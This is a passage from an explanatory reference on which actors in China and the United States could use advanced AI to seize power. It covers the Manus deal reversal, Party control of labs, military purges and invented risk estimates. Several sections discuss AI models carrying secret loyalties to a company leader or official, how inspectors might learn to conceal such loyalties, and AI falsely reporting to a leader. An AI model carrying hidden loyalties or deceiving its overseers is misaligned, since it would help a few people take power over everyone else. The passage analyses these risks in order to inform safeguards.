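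Within days, on 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exports, data and investment. In March, while officials were still deciding whether Meta could keep the company, the authorities restricted two founders whom Meta wanted to employ from leaving China, according to The Decoder. Chambers notes, however, that the original newspaper report described advice to stay rather than a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

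On 27 April, the NDRC announced that the investment review office had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the whole announcement in one sentence. The office gave no reasons, and the Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final, so the companies could not appeal or sue.

Chambers suggests how the office could claim authority over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean company. Chinese law counts "indirect" investment in China as foreign investment, and the office referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a particular company. The office could therefore treat the product, its engineers and its Chinese origins as one continuous business, wherever the owners had registered it. This reading is plausible, but the office has not confirmed it.

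The order was hard to carry out because Meta had already integrated the technology and investors had received their money. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* cites a report that officials gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data from Meta's systems. Former investors including Tencent planned to cooperate. By June, Meta had barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta's social networks don't operate in mainland China, but the company earns billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers, which may have given it another reason to comply.

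Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that Manus became independent again on 1 September under its founding team. A few weeks later it began hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had abandoned the year before. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that Manus then raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and that the press had earlier reported a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had offered. The two founders had meanwhile appeared at a product launch in Singapore.

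The founders kept their company and may have ended up richer, but they couldn't choose its owner. Zhou thinks officials wanted to keep important technology, data and engineers from going to an American competitor, and to show that a company could not escape their authority by moving to Singapore. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it carried "a strong intention to stop follow-on deals". The commentary account Yuyuan Tantian called the decision unusual in its timing and force, but argued that it was not a general ban on AI companies going abroad.

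### State steering and the case against seizure

The Cairo Review essay calls this combination of powers "state steering", under which companies keep their owners and much of their freedom to experiment. It argues that China has less need than the United States to nationalise a developer, because the Chinese state can already get most of what it wants without doing so. Seizing a leading lab could also weaken it, because its best researchers might leave and the rest might work more slowly under bureaucratic managers.

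The Ant and Manus cases support the first part of this argument. Officials reduced the founder's control over Ant and reversed the sale of Manus to one of the world's largest corporations, without taking ownership of either business. But both disputes concerned publicly known deals, so neither is evidence that officials could detect what a developer was secretly training into a model, or direct that training themselves. For that they would need people inside the lab who understood the work and reported honestly.

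The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures under five conditions:

- a lab or model becomes indispensable while its owners resist official guidance, especially on military, security or social control;
- a model contributes to a serious cyberattack, biological threat or episode of unrest, or spreads political information that officials can't contain;
- a war or acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power;
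- an American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's;
- leading labs escape control of their computing power, for example by using data centres or investors abroad.

Even then, according to the essay, officials would probably begin with tighter licences, a stronger Party presence, compulsory government access and direct instructions, and take formal ownership only if these failed. A Chinese developer could therefore lose nearly all its independence without the state announcing a takeover. Outsiders would find this loss much harder to date than an American handover, which would probably involve a contract, a court case or an act of Congress.

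The fourth condition is especially important for timing. If an American company automated AI research first, Chinese leaders might decide that they could no longer let private founders run China's AI labs, even if those founders had done nothing disloyal.

### What limits this control

Officials depend on young researchers and private founders they can't easily replace. These people produced much of the work that made Chinese labs competitive, and they can slow down, change jobs or leave the field even if they can't leave the country. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* interprets the travel limits as a sign that Beijing treats researchers themselves as a strategic asset. Fortune points out that the limits could make Chinese companies less attractive to the people they most need. The limits could also discourage Chinese researchers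 abroad from coming home.

Foreign money may become scarcer too. After the Manus order, investors in Chinese AI companies warned that such interventions could deter foreign backers. Around the same time, China's securities regulator was tightening the rules for companies that hold Chinese businesses through offshore entities and list in Hong Kong, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Manus raised plenty of money after the order, but Chinese investment firms led the round. This suggests that the policy can redirect a promising company towards domestic capital, though one popular start-up is weak evidence about other companies.

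Different parts of the state also have different priorities. Seven agencies, including those responsible for the internet, policing, industry, science and economic planning, jointly issued the 2023 measures. The CAC worries about the content models show the public, while economic officials want companies to build and sell models quickly. An early draft of the measures required all generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. Under the final version, companies need only take effective steps to improve accuracy, and the state commits to "tolerant and cautious" management of the industry.

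The city governments of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou also compete for successful AI companies, which bring jobs, taxes and prestige. A city that hosts a famous lab has reason to help it through regulatory filings and little reason to report its problems to the central government. Central leaders can overrule a city once they pay attention, but they can't supervise every training run.

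Pressure to use Chinese technology can slow a lab's research. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. According to the report, training repeatedly failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. DeepSeek didn't confirm this account. If accurate, it is an example of what The Cairo Review calls "over-steering", in which official demands gradually weaken the labs that the state wants to succeed.

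These limits reduce the state's ability to make a lab succeed far more than its ability to stop one. An official who doesn't understand a model can still close the company's offices, cut off its electricity or detain its founder. A founder might gain some months of secrecy from a friendly city government or a distracted ministry, but he would have no lawful way to resist once national leaders moved against him. Which officials could use that control for their own benefit depends on politics inside the Party.

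### Whether Chinese labs work for the military

The Cairo Review also claims there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are "deeply involved in the Chinese military-industrial complex", but American officials have said otherwise. In January 2025, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, saying that its research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu rejected the accusation. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the armed forces and related organisations. Reuters could not independently verify this.

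That October, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress that Alibaba and Baidu, another large developer, belonged on the Pentagon's list of companies that help the Chinese military. Alibaba denied being a military company. American law lets the Pentagon list a company for fairly loose ties to China's defence industry, so being listed would not prove that a company builds weapons. The American government also competes with China and has published little of the evidence behind its claims.

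Procurement records provide a partial check. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and other defence buyers published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and their institutes remained the leading suppliers, but many younger private companies also won contracts, including a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that also trains large language models. The study's data end just before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen.

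DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so an army unit or a contractor can download one and adapt it without asking the company. Chinese military researchers did the same with Meta's Llama model, according to papers that came to light in 2024, and Meta had not authorised it. A tender that mentions DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that the company took part. It would be far more serious if DeepSeek's staff had provided services directly, as the State Department official alleged, but there is little public evidence that they did.

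The essay's claim is too strong if it means that there is no evidence of military ties. Some Chinese developers have sold to the armed forces, and officials have accused others of doing so. The claim is more defensible as a comparison with the United States, because nothing public about DeepSeek or Alibaba matches the reports that Anthropic placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the PLA doesn't publish its most sensitive contracts.

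Open weights also weaken a Chinese developer's bargaining position. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the Pentagon needed the company's permission to use Claude. A Chinese lab that has published its model can't withhold that version from the PLA. It can only refuse to help adapt it or to supply the next one. But any secret loyalty the developer trained into the model would also be in the copy an army downloads.

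## Who could concentrate power in China, and when

China's top leader could lose power to the public or to the officials who help him govern. AI already helps the Party-state control the population. But it could let the leader stop depending on officials, police and soldiers only much later, once it can do their work. Until then, the officials and officers he depends on are the people best placed to use AI against him.

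### Two problems of authoritarian rule

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that every dictator has to solve two problems. The first, "authoritarian control," is holding down a majority that has no share in power. The second, "authoritarian power-sharing," is managing the allies a ruler needs to govern, any of whom might help to remove him.

A ruler can promise these allies safety and influence, but no independent court can make him keep his word, and either side may resort to violence. Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a ruler who can't commit to sparing his loyal friends is in permanent danger of overthrow. She thinks that ruling parties can make his promises more believable.

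Historically, authoritarian rulers have faced a greater threat from their allies than from the public. Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose fall he could explain, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. The rest fell to assassins or foreign intervention. The data exclude rulers who died naturally or left office according to the rules, so they don't measure how likely a particular ruler is to fall. But they suggest that a ruler who uses AI only to watch the public is neglecting the greater threat, from insiders.

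Svolik also distinguishes two kinds of autocracy. In a contested autocracy, the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, which limits what he does to them. An established autocrat has taken so much power from his allies that they can no longer threaten him. Stalin reached this position through his purges and ruled until he died of a stroke. Established autocrats are rare because allies usually have the motive and the means to stop a ruler before he gets that far.

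In 2012, Svolik used China as an example of regular, institutionalised succession. Top officials served no more than two five-year terms, and the Party's leading bodies met regularly under formal rules. But he argued that such rules hold only while a leader's allies are strong enough to punish him for breaking them. They restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping. Xi Jinping has since moved China back towards the pattern under Mao and Deng. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as Party leader in 2022.

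### How AI helps control the population

The most careful evidence on AI and unrest in China comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. It identifies 28,023 of those contracts as being between facial-recognition companies and police or other security bodies. In one, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

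They first asked whether unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its normal variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Richer or faster-changing places might have had both more unrest and more AI purchases, so they also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. That estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

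It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. The team therefore looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely, and found that it had a smaller effect where police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's accumulated AI purchases reduced this effect by about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

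The effect of AI without cameras is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only two of the team's four versions of the analysis, and only at the weaker 10% level in the other two. Police forces also didn't buy AI at random, so places with more of it may have differed in other ways that reduced unrest. The team partly addressed this by testing whether AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, affected unrest, and found no clear effect.

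Beraja and colleagues relied on news reports, which censorship could distort, and inferred the police's political motives from the timing of purchases. They found similar patterns for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity, which makes censorship a less likely explanation. They don't claim that AI is the main source of China's stability. Their data end before large language models became widespread and cover only unrest among the public.

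One of their smaller findings was that police forces hired significantly fewer people a year after buying AI, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This bears on power-sharing because it is a limited example of AI replacing some of the people the state relies on for coercion. But the remaining officers still ran the systems and decided whom to arrest.

More recent protest counts help test whether AI has solved the problem of control. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* recorded 5,343 acts of dissent in 2025, 44% more than the 3,704 in 2024. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2026* recorded 846 between April and June 2026, down from 1,363 in the last quarter of 2025. Homeowners, many of them affected by the property crisis, accounted for a record 36% of the 846, according to Freedom House.

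These counts don't contradict Beraja and colleagues, because a property crisis could cause more protests than AI prevents. But people could clearly still protest in large numbers. The counts are also uncertain, because the monitor gathers most of its data from Chinese social media. Its research lead has said the real number of protests is much higher, Tibetan Review reported. If AI helped censors delete posts faster, the recorded number could fall even if just as many people protested.

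The state has meanwhile extended AI to other forms of control. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines how Chinese language models censor politically sensitive images and how police, courts and prisons use AI. According to the institute's website, The Strategist, the Party already uses generative AI to deepen repression. The Human Rights Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that supported the institute's report, says AI is making political control more sophisticated and easier to scale. These sources are evidence that the state has adopted the technology, but they do not measure how much dissent it prevents.

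### Why AI may solve power-sharing late

Xi already leads the Party, the state and the armed forces, so AI can add little to his formal authority. But he cannot be certain that other people will carry out his orders. Officials can stall or lie to him, generals can refuse to move their troops, and the guards who protect him could arrest him.

Svolik points out that repression makes this worse, because the weapons and organisation that let soldiers suppress the ruler's opponents also let them act against the ruler. Some dictators keep their armies weak for this reason. Tunisia's former president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept his small and badly equipped. But a Chinese leader who wants to be able to fight over Taiwan can't do that.

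AI loyal only to the leader could remove this trade-off, since he could have a strong army without powerful generals. But it would have to replace nearly everyone who could stop him. If drones replaced most of the infantry and fifty engineers could still change the drones' instructions, those engineers would have more influence than the soldiers had. Partial automation could therefore make a leader more dependent on a few people.

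AI could help him watch his allies long before it could replace them. A language model could search officials' messages, travel records and bank transfers for signs of disloyalty, a task for which facial recognition is of little use. The Party's discipline commission, which investigates officials, promised in October 2026 to "leverage technology", according to Freedom Bunker's *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), an opinionated account of a Party Central Committee meeting. The commission punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of that year, so it already has many cases in which to use such tools.

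Even modest gains in surveillance could help protect a leader, because a plot needs several people to join. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing the leader takes at least 5 of 20 key officials, and that each has an independent 10% chance of joining. The chance of finding enough plotters is about 4%. If surveillance halved each official's chance of joining to 5%, the chance of finding enough would fall to about 0.3%. Real officials influence one another, which makes plots more likely than in this calculation. The people running the surveillance could also exempt themselves from it.

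### The purges of senior officers

In January 2026, the Party placed its most senior general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation. He had been Xi's deputy on the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, and his father had been close to Xi's father. By the end of October, the Party had expelled both him and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) reports that only two of the commission's seven seats were then filled, by Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who had led its discipline body.

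The purge extends far beyond the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026, according to the Rio Times. *How Xi Jinping's sweeping military purge echoed*, by Rishika Singh, cites Suyash Desai, an analyst of the Chinese military, as saying that the Party had purged more than 55% of the army's top leadership. In June, the national legislature removed six generals at once, Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*.

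These events suggest that Xi is close to being an established autocrat. In a contested autocracy, a ruler who attacked his top general would risk a rebellion, but there is no public sign that any troops tried to protect Zhang. Okezone's *Pembersihan Militer Tiongkok, Jenderal Senior Sekutu Dekat Xi Jinping Ikut Dicopot* (2026) reports that analysts think the purges have tightened Xi's control of the army but may have made it less ready to fight.

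The purges also show how much Xi still depends on people he doesn't trust. He can dismiss any particular general, but he has to find another to do the job. He has removed his own appointees as well as officers he inherited. The Rocket Force, which runs China's nuclear missiles, lost its commander in 2023. The replacement came from the navy, presumably because he had no ties to the officers under suspicion, but the Party expelled him too in October 2025. According to Rishika Singh, no successor had appeared in public a year later. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts.

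Outsiders can't tell how much of this is about corruption and how much about loyalty. The army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of damaging Xi's authority and the army's ability to fight, and Freedom Bunker says the expulsion notice accused them of "forming cliques". If they did form cliques, senior officers could still organise among themselves despite intense surveillance. If the charge was a pretext, Xi may have wanted to break up a network before it became a threat. Either way, he would have good reason to want an army that can operate without generals.

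A leader who relied on autonomous weapons would still have to trust the people who built them. Freedom Bunker lists several former heads of state aerospace, missile and shipbuilding companies among the officials whose expulsion the Central Committee had just confirmed. Such companies would probably build many of China's autonomous weapons. If a leader can't trust their managers to be honest about money, he has reason to doubt that the weapons they build would obey him.

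### Succession and the 2027 congress

The Party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, and Freedom Bunker expects Xi, who will be 74, to get a fourth five-year term. The leaders chosen then would normally stay in place until 2032, so they may decide how China automates its AI research and how far the armed forces rely on machines. At the time of the congress, the Party and the army will probably still need people for nearly everything, so ambitious officials will have to compete for top posts by winning over other officials.

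Xi has not publicly named a successor. Doing so would give discontented officials someone to gather around, and the successor might try to take power early. But without a named successor, a power struggle is more likely if Xi dies or becomes too ill to govern. In October 1976, less than a month after Mao died, senior leaders called several of his closest allies to a meeting and arrested them. Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' bodyguards, supplied the men who made the arrests.

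Singularly loyal AI would worsen this dilemma. If the army's machines obeyed only Xi, they would have no legitimate commander after his death. If he programmed them to obey a named successor, that person would have a strong motive to hasten the transfer. If a committee had to approve the transfer, its members would regain some of the power they had lost to the machines. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a ruler might even use AI to keep pursuing his goals far into the future. This is the most speculative possibility, since the AI would have to keep following the ruler's wishes after his death while living people tried to change it.

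### The leader's rivals

The security services are probably the leader's most dangerous rivals once AI becomes very capable. They include the police, the intelligence agencies and the units that guard top leaders. They run much of the surveillance, can demand help from AI developers, and would be a natural choice to inspect any model the Party wanted to trust. By inspecting models for hidden loyalties, they would also learn how to conceal them. But these services watch one another, and their chiefs have lost power before. Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen domestic security as one of the Party's nine top leaders, was sentenced in 2015 to life in prison for corruption and other crimes.

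Army commanders have far more firepower but fewer chances to plot. Political commissars share authority with them, and the discipline commission investigates them. Desai says the Party has purged almost all the commanders and commissars of the five regional commands, and has purged some posts more than once. Their best opportunity might come while the army is partly automated, before the leader has reliable controls over who can give the machines orders.

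Party factions have little force of their own, but they can offer a new leader legitimacy through a vote of the Party's ruling bodies, and can unite police and army officers behind a plan. They are therefore most dangerous to Xi while people still run the state, especially during a succession crisis. But removing him would not necessarily concentrate power. The new leader would owe his position to a coalition that could remove him too, and might have to accept a return to term limits.

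Company founders have the weakest position. Officials could move against an AI founder as quickly as they did against Ant Group's, long before the police or army depended on a model he had made secretly loyal to him. A state official who had secretly recruited a few of the founder's engineers might be better placed than the founder to use a model's secret loyalty.

The table ranks the actors by how likely each would be to succeed in concentrating power, with 1 the most likely. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, and the leader is far more likely to succeed than the others at every stage.

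| Actor | Assistance | Research automation | Institutional replacement | What the actor would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top leader | 1 | 1 | 1 | Machines that obey him and engineers who don't betray him |
| Security services | 3 | 2 | 2 | Control of the systems that watch or protect the leader |
| Army commanders | 4 | 4 | 3 | Machine units that accept their orders over the leader's |
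| Party factions | 2 | 3 | 5 | A succession crisis and allies with force |
| Company founders | 5 | 5 | 4 | A secret loyalty that survives until the state depends on it |

In the last stage, factions fall below founders to the bottom of the ranking, because factions draw their strength from human allies, whom AI would replace. Founders are unlikely to succeed at any stage, but by the last one, AI that they had earlier made loyal to them could command real force.

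### High from the start, or rising late?

AI may change little because power in China is already extremely concentrated. Xi can remove the country's top general, no independent court can overrule him, and China has abolished the two-term limit that would have ended his presidency in 2023. On this view, the danger is high at every stage, and better AI only makes an existing dictatorship more efficient.

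This view fits ordinary citizens better than the elite. A homeowner or a journalist in China has no reliable way to check the leader even now. But officials could still reverse the leader's control if enough of them acted together, and they can change direction after a leader dies. Within about five years of Mao's death, his successors had begun to reverse many of his economic policies and had publicly criticised his mistakes. An automated state could remove both possibilities, so the risk probably rises most steeply in the institutional replacement stage.

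The rise could begin sooner, though. Surveillance of officials might make plots much harder during the assistance stage, as the invented numbers above illustrate, and automated research could make that surveillance much more capable. This would strengthen the leader's position well before the first robot army. But he would still depend on the people who operated the surveillance, and they could remove him.

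This pattern would not hold if AI proved bad at spotting disloyalty, or if automation reached the police and army before the rest of government. In the second case, the leader might become almost impossible to remove while he still needed millions of civil servants, who could make his policies fail but would have little force to use against him.

### What could keep the leader insecure

More surveillance doesn't necessarily give a ruler better information. Local officials have good reason to hide problems from Beijing, and an AI trained on their reports could repeat their falsehoods and make them sound more certain. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news coverage of local unrest helps the central government learn what local officials are hiding. If AI stopped people from protesting or deleted every report of a protest, Beijing could lose that source of information. AI built to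 please the leader might also falsely report that his commanders are loyal and his weapons work.

AI could also improve his information by comparing officials' reports with satellite images, electricity use or bank records, which are harder to falsify together. If his information were still false, it would be more likely to lead to bad decisions than to his removal. His allies might remove him for serious mistakes while the state still needed people, but he might survive the same mistakes in a fully automated state, even as the country suffered for them.

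A hidden loyalty in an AI model would be more dangerous to a Chinese leader personally. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are the most likely people to introduce one, but they also mention government officials and foreign adversaries. He would have to worry about all three. If he replaced his bodyguards and generals with copies of one model, a single hidden instruction could turn them all against him at once, which no human conspirator could easily arrange.

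China's leader could reduce this risk with safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend to democracies, such as several suppliers, independent inspections and divided command. In China, these safeguards might protect him from his engineers and generals but leave his own power unchecked. They would also require more people with technical knowledge, and he would have to trust each additional inspector.

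Early supervision of AI developers may not make Xi Jinping safe. This has made it much harder for a founder to build an independent centre of power, but founders were never the most likely to overthrow a Chinese leader. The state gave its supervisory powers to officials, who have access to the Party's leaders that founders lack. A security chief who could inspect every advanced model, read the developers' private records and decide who travelled abroad would know more about China's AI than Xi did. Xi could appoint another agency to watch him, but would then have to decide whether to trust that agency's chief.

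## How the starting point changes which actor is most dangerous, and when

At every stage of AI's development, China's top leader is the person there most likely to concentrate power. In the United States, the greatest danger probably comes from company leaders while AI is taking over research, and from the president once AI replaces soldiers and officials, provided the government has gained control of the labs by then.

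### The actors compared

The ratings in the table are this reference's own judgement, and no study has measured them. Each one describes how likely an actor would be, relative to the other entries, to concentrate power during a stage if AI reached that stage, so "High" doesn't mean more likely than not. The American ratings assume that the federal government gains effective control of the leading labs between the second and third stages.

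| Actor | Assistance | Research automation | Institutional replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company leaders | Low: they need staff who can refuse | Medium: they have the best models and few witnesses, but no army | Medium: loyalties they planted earlier might survive the handover |
| US president | Low: soldiers, officials and judges can resist | Medium: he could get early use of the best AI, but still needs people | High: machines could obey orders that people would refuse |
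| US generals and intelligence chiefs | Low: troops are loyal to the Constitution | Low: better hacking tools don't win over troops | Medium: one officer might command too many weapons |
| China's top leader | Medium: few formal checks remain | Medium: AI helps him watch his allies, but he still needs them | High: he could do without allies |
| Chinese security chiefs and generals | Low: the Party watches and purges them | Low: some inspect the models, but other agencies watch them | Medium: they might control the machines that guard the leader |
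| Chinese Party factions | Low: a new leader would depend on a coalition | Low: surveillance makes plots harder | Low: their human allies no longer matter |
| Chinese company founders | Low: officials can stop them quickly | Low: secrecy might gain them some months | Low: few planted loyalties would get this far |

The starting point matters most for company leaders during research automation. An American chief executive and a Chinese founder could have equally good models and equally few human researchers, but the founder would work under officials who can detain him and already expect to know what he is building. By the last stage the two countries look more alike, because the head of state is the most dangerous actor in both.

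American company leaders still rate below "high" in the last stage, partly because of a technical obstacle that Davidson described to Filan. Specialised systems, perhaps hundreds of them, will probably fly drones and steer robots, rather than a company's main model. The main model would have to help design all of these systems to secretly obey the company's leader, and military contractors might notice flaws in the designs. Davidson thinks it may be hard to know in advance whether such a plan would work.

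A president might be able to seize power before the last stage. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson said that more limited drones and robots could be enough for a coup, but that the existing military might then take back control. The plotters would probably need a source of legitimacy, such as a sitting president who pressed the military not to intervene.

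The high ratings in the last column may be temporary. Davidson expects the risk to rise and then fall. If governments and armies adopt AI that preserves the balance of power, a coup could become much harder than it is now, because the AI would never help with one. The last stage could be permanent if they instead adopt AI that obeys one person.

### A worked example

The percentages in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is one actor's chance of success in one stage, assuming that nobody has succeeded in an earlier stage.

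| Actor | Assistance | Research automation | Institutional replacement | Success at any stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company leaders | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6.9% |
| US president | 1% | 2% | 6% | 8.8% |
| Chinese founders | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| China's top leader | 2% | 4% | 8% | 13.4% |

The last column is one minus the product of an actor's chances of *not* succeeding in each stage. For US company leaders, 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.98 is about 0.931, which leaves a 6.9% chance of success. The same method gives a total for each country. The chance that neither American actor succeeds is 0.931 × 0.912, or about 0.849, so the American total is 15.1%. The Chinese total is 14.1%. Both calculations assume the chances are independent.

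Company leaders' chance falls from 4% to 2% only if, by the last stage, the government has taken control of the labs and found most of the loyalties planted in their models. Otherwise, company leaders would probably have their best chance in the last stage, when models with those loyalties could control weapons.

The two national totals are nearly equal, at 15.1% for the United States and 14.1% for China. The American risk comes from two kinds of people, whose chances peak at different stages, while almost all of the Chinese risk comes from one person, whose chances keep rising. Which safeguards are worth having therefore depends heavily on the country. If inspectors could eliminate any chance of a private developer taking power during research automation, the American total would fall to 11.5%, but the Chinese total would fall only to 13.7%.

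### If the handover fails

If the handover fails, the government might never take control of the labs, or it might take formal control while company leaders still decide what the models do. In the last stage, company leaders would then have a 6% chance of success instead of 2%, because the army would depend on systems loyal to them. The president's chance would fall from 6% to 3%, because systems that appear to obey him may obey someone else.

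With these figures, the total risk from company leaders rises from 6.9% to 10.7%, and the total risk from the president falls from 8.8% to 5.9%. Company leaders replace the president as the most dangerous actor, but the overall American risk barely changes, from 15.1% to 15.9%, so someone who tracked only the national figure could miss the shift.

Fast AI progress makes a failed handover more likely, mainly because institutions can't speed up as much as technology can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this "asymmetric acceleration" and compares it to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Rigid schedules can also slow agencies down. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days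 ahead.

Reviews of AI in 2026 were slow in the same way. Trump's June order allowed up to 30 days to examine a model before release, and METR published its assessment of Anthropic about twelve weeks after starting it. If AI improved ten times as fast, it would make ten months of progress at today's pace in those 30 days, and more than two years of progress in those twelve weeks. Officials would be deciding how to control models that the company had already replaced.

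Elections could also come too late. Davidson expects that the danger of an AI-enabled coup will probably emerge and be settled within four years, with no election in between. Voters would still have some influence because politicians would care about the next election, but voters couldn't remove a government that had mishandled the handover until the danger had already been settled.

The sequence could be especially short because AI is much better at coding than at controlling robots. Asked about the next five years, Davidson said he couldn't rule out AI research being automated in three years, a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later, and robot soldiers or political capture a year after that. On that timeline, the government would have about two years to take control of the labs, understand what they had built and check it for hidden loyalties.

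A fast-moving company might also be so far ahead of everyone else by then that only its own staff and models could explain its systems to the officials taking them over. Respondents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* named regulatory capture as one of their top concerns, fearing that labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. That concern is broader than coups, but a lab that had captured its overseers would find it much easier to keep its power through a handover.

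Rapid progress can help company leaders, but it could also frighten officials into acting early, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that they could act within hours. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* points out that in one ending of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the government partly nationalised AI before the point of no return. The chief executive became only one of several members of an oversight committee.

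A company leader in a hurry would also have less time to make his models' loyalty undetectable. Davidson told Filan that a company might spend most of a period of explosive progress expecting to get caught. If anyone kept a copy of an old model, a new test could expose its loyalty five years later.

Slower progress would give the government more time to complete the handover. This would help restrain company leaders but could increase the president's chances of seizing power, and Congress and the courts would have to use the same time to restrain him. In China, speed would have less effect on which actor is most dangerous, because officials are already involved with the labs. A founder who concealed a breakthrough for three months would get further if progress were fast, but he would still need to hide his models' loyalty to him from officials while the police and army adopted them.

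### What the sum leaves out

The actors' chances aren't independent, because they all depend on how capable AI becomes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes useful enough to help anyone take power, and that if it does, every American percentage in the example doubles. The American total would then be 14.2% instead of 15.1%. A shared cause like this barely changes the total when the individual chances are this small.

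Dependence between actors matters more when one actor's preparations change what the others can do. A company leader who builds secret loyalties into the army's AI reduces the president's chance of using that army. A president who weakens the courts early on could make it easier for anyone to seize power later, including someone who overthrows him. Davidson and colleagues say that singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access reinforce one another, making the overall risk higher than if they were independent.

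The example also has no row for a pact between a president and a company leader. Adding an invented 2% chance of a successful pact in the last stage would raise the American total from 15.1% to 16.8%. The actual effect could be larger, because the president and the company leader each have powers the other lacks. The example also leaves out generals and security chiefs, although the first table rates them "medium" in the last stage.

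### The greater harm of a coup in the leading country

Adding up probabilities treats every successful coup as equally harmful. In the example, the American total is only slightly higher than the Chinese one, so a modest difference in harm could change which country poses the greater danger. China would pose the greater risk if a coup there did about 7% more harm than one in the United States. If an American coup did twice as much harm as a Chinese one, the American risk would be more than double the Chinese risk.

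Davidson and colleagues argue that very rapid AI progress might make one country far more powerful than all the others, so whoever seized power there could end up controlling the rest of the world. They say this country is currently the United States but could be China in future. This is a reason to give the leading country heavy weight, but how much depends on which country leads when a coup happens and whether its lead is large enough to overcome other countries' armies and economies.

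A coup would also change how a leading country used its power. Davidson told Filan that he thinks the United States is unlikely to completely dominate the rest of the world if it avoids a coup, because many of its powerful groups value democracy, trade and good relations with allies. Its AI companies would also compete for foreign customers, which would keep prices down. A dictator could make them all charge extortionate prices and set foreign policy without having to satisfy anyone else.

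How much weight to give the rest of the world is partly a moral question. Davidson describes one view concerned mainly with who controls humanity's long-term future, on which a coup in a weaker country matters much less. He contrasts this with a humanitarian view, on which such a coup is awful for the people who live there. On the humanitarian view, a coup in China would affect about four times as many residents as one in the United States, though Americans have more political freedom to lose.

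The harm also depends on who takes power. Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be very bad but better than rule by one, because ten people bring more moral views and have to compromise. He also cares whether the new rulers are competent and open to other people's ideas, and he expects company leaders to be more competent on average than heads of state. If he is right, a failed handover might do less harm than the example's totals suggest, although a competent dictator might also be harder to remove.

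### Published estimates

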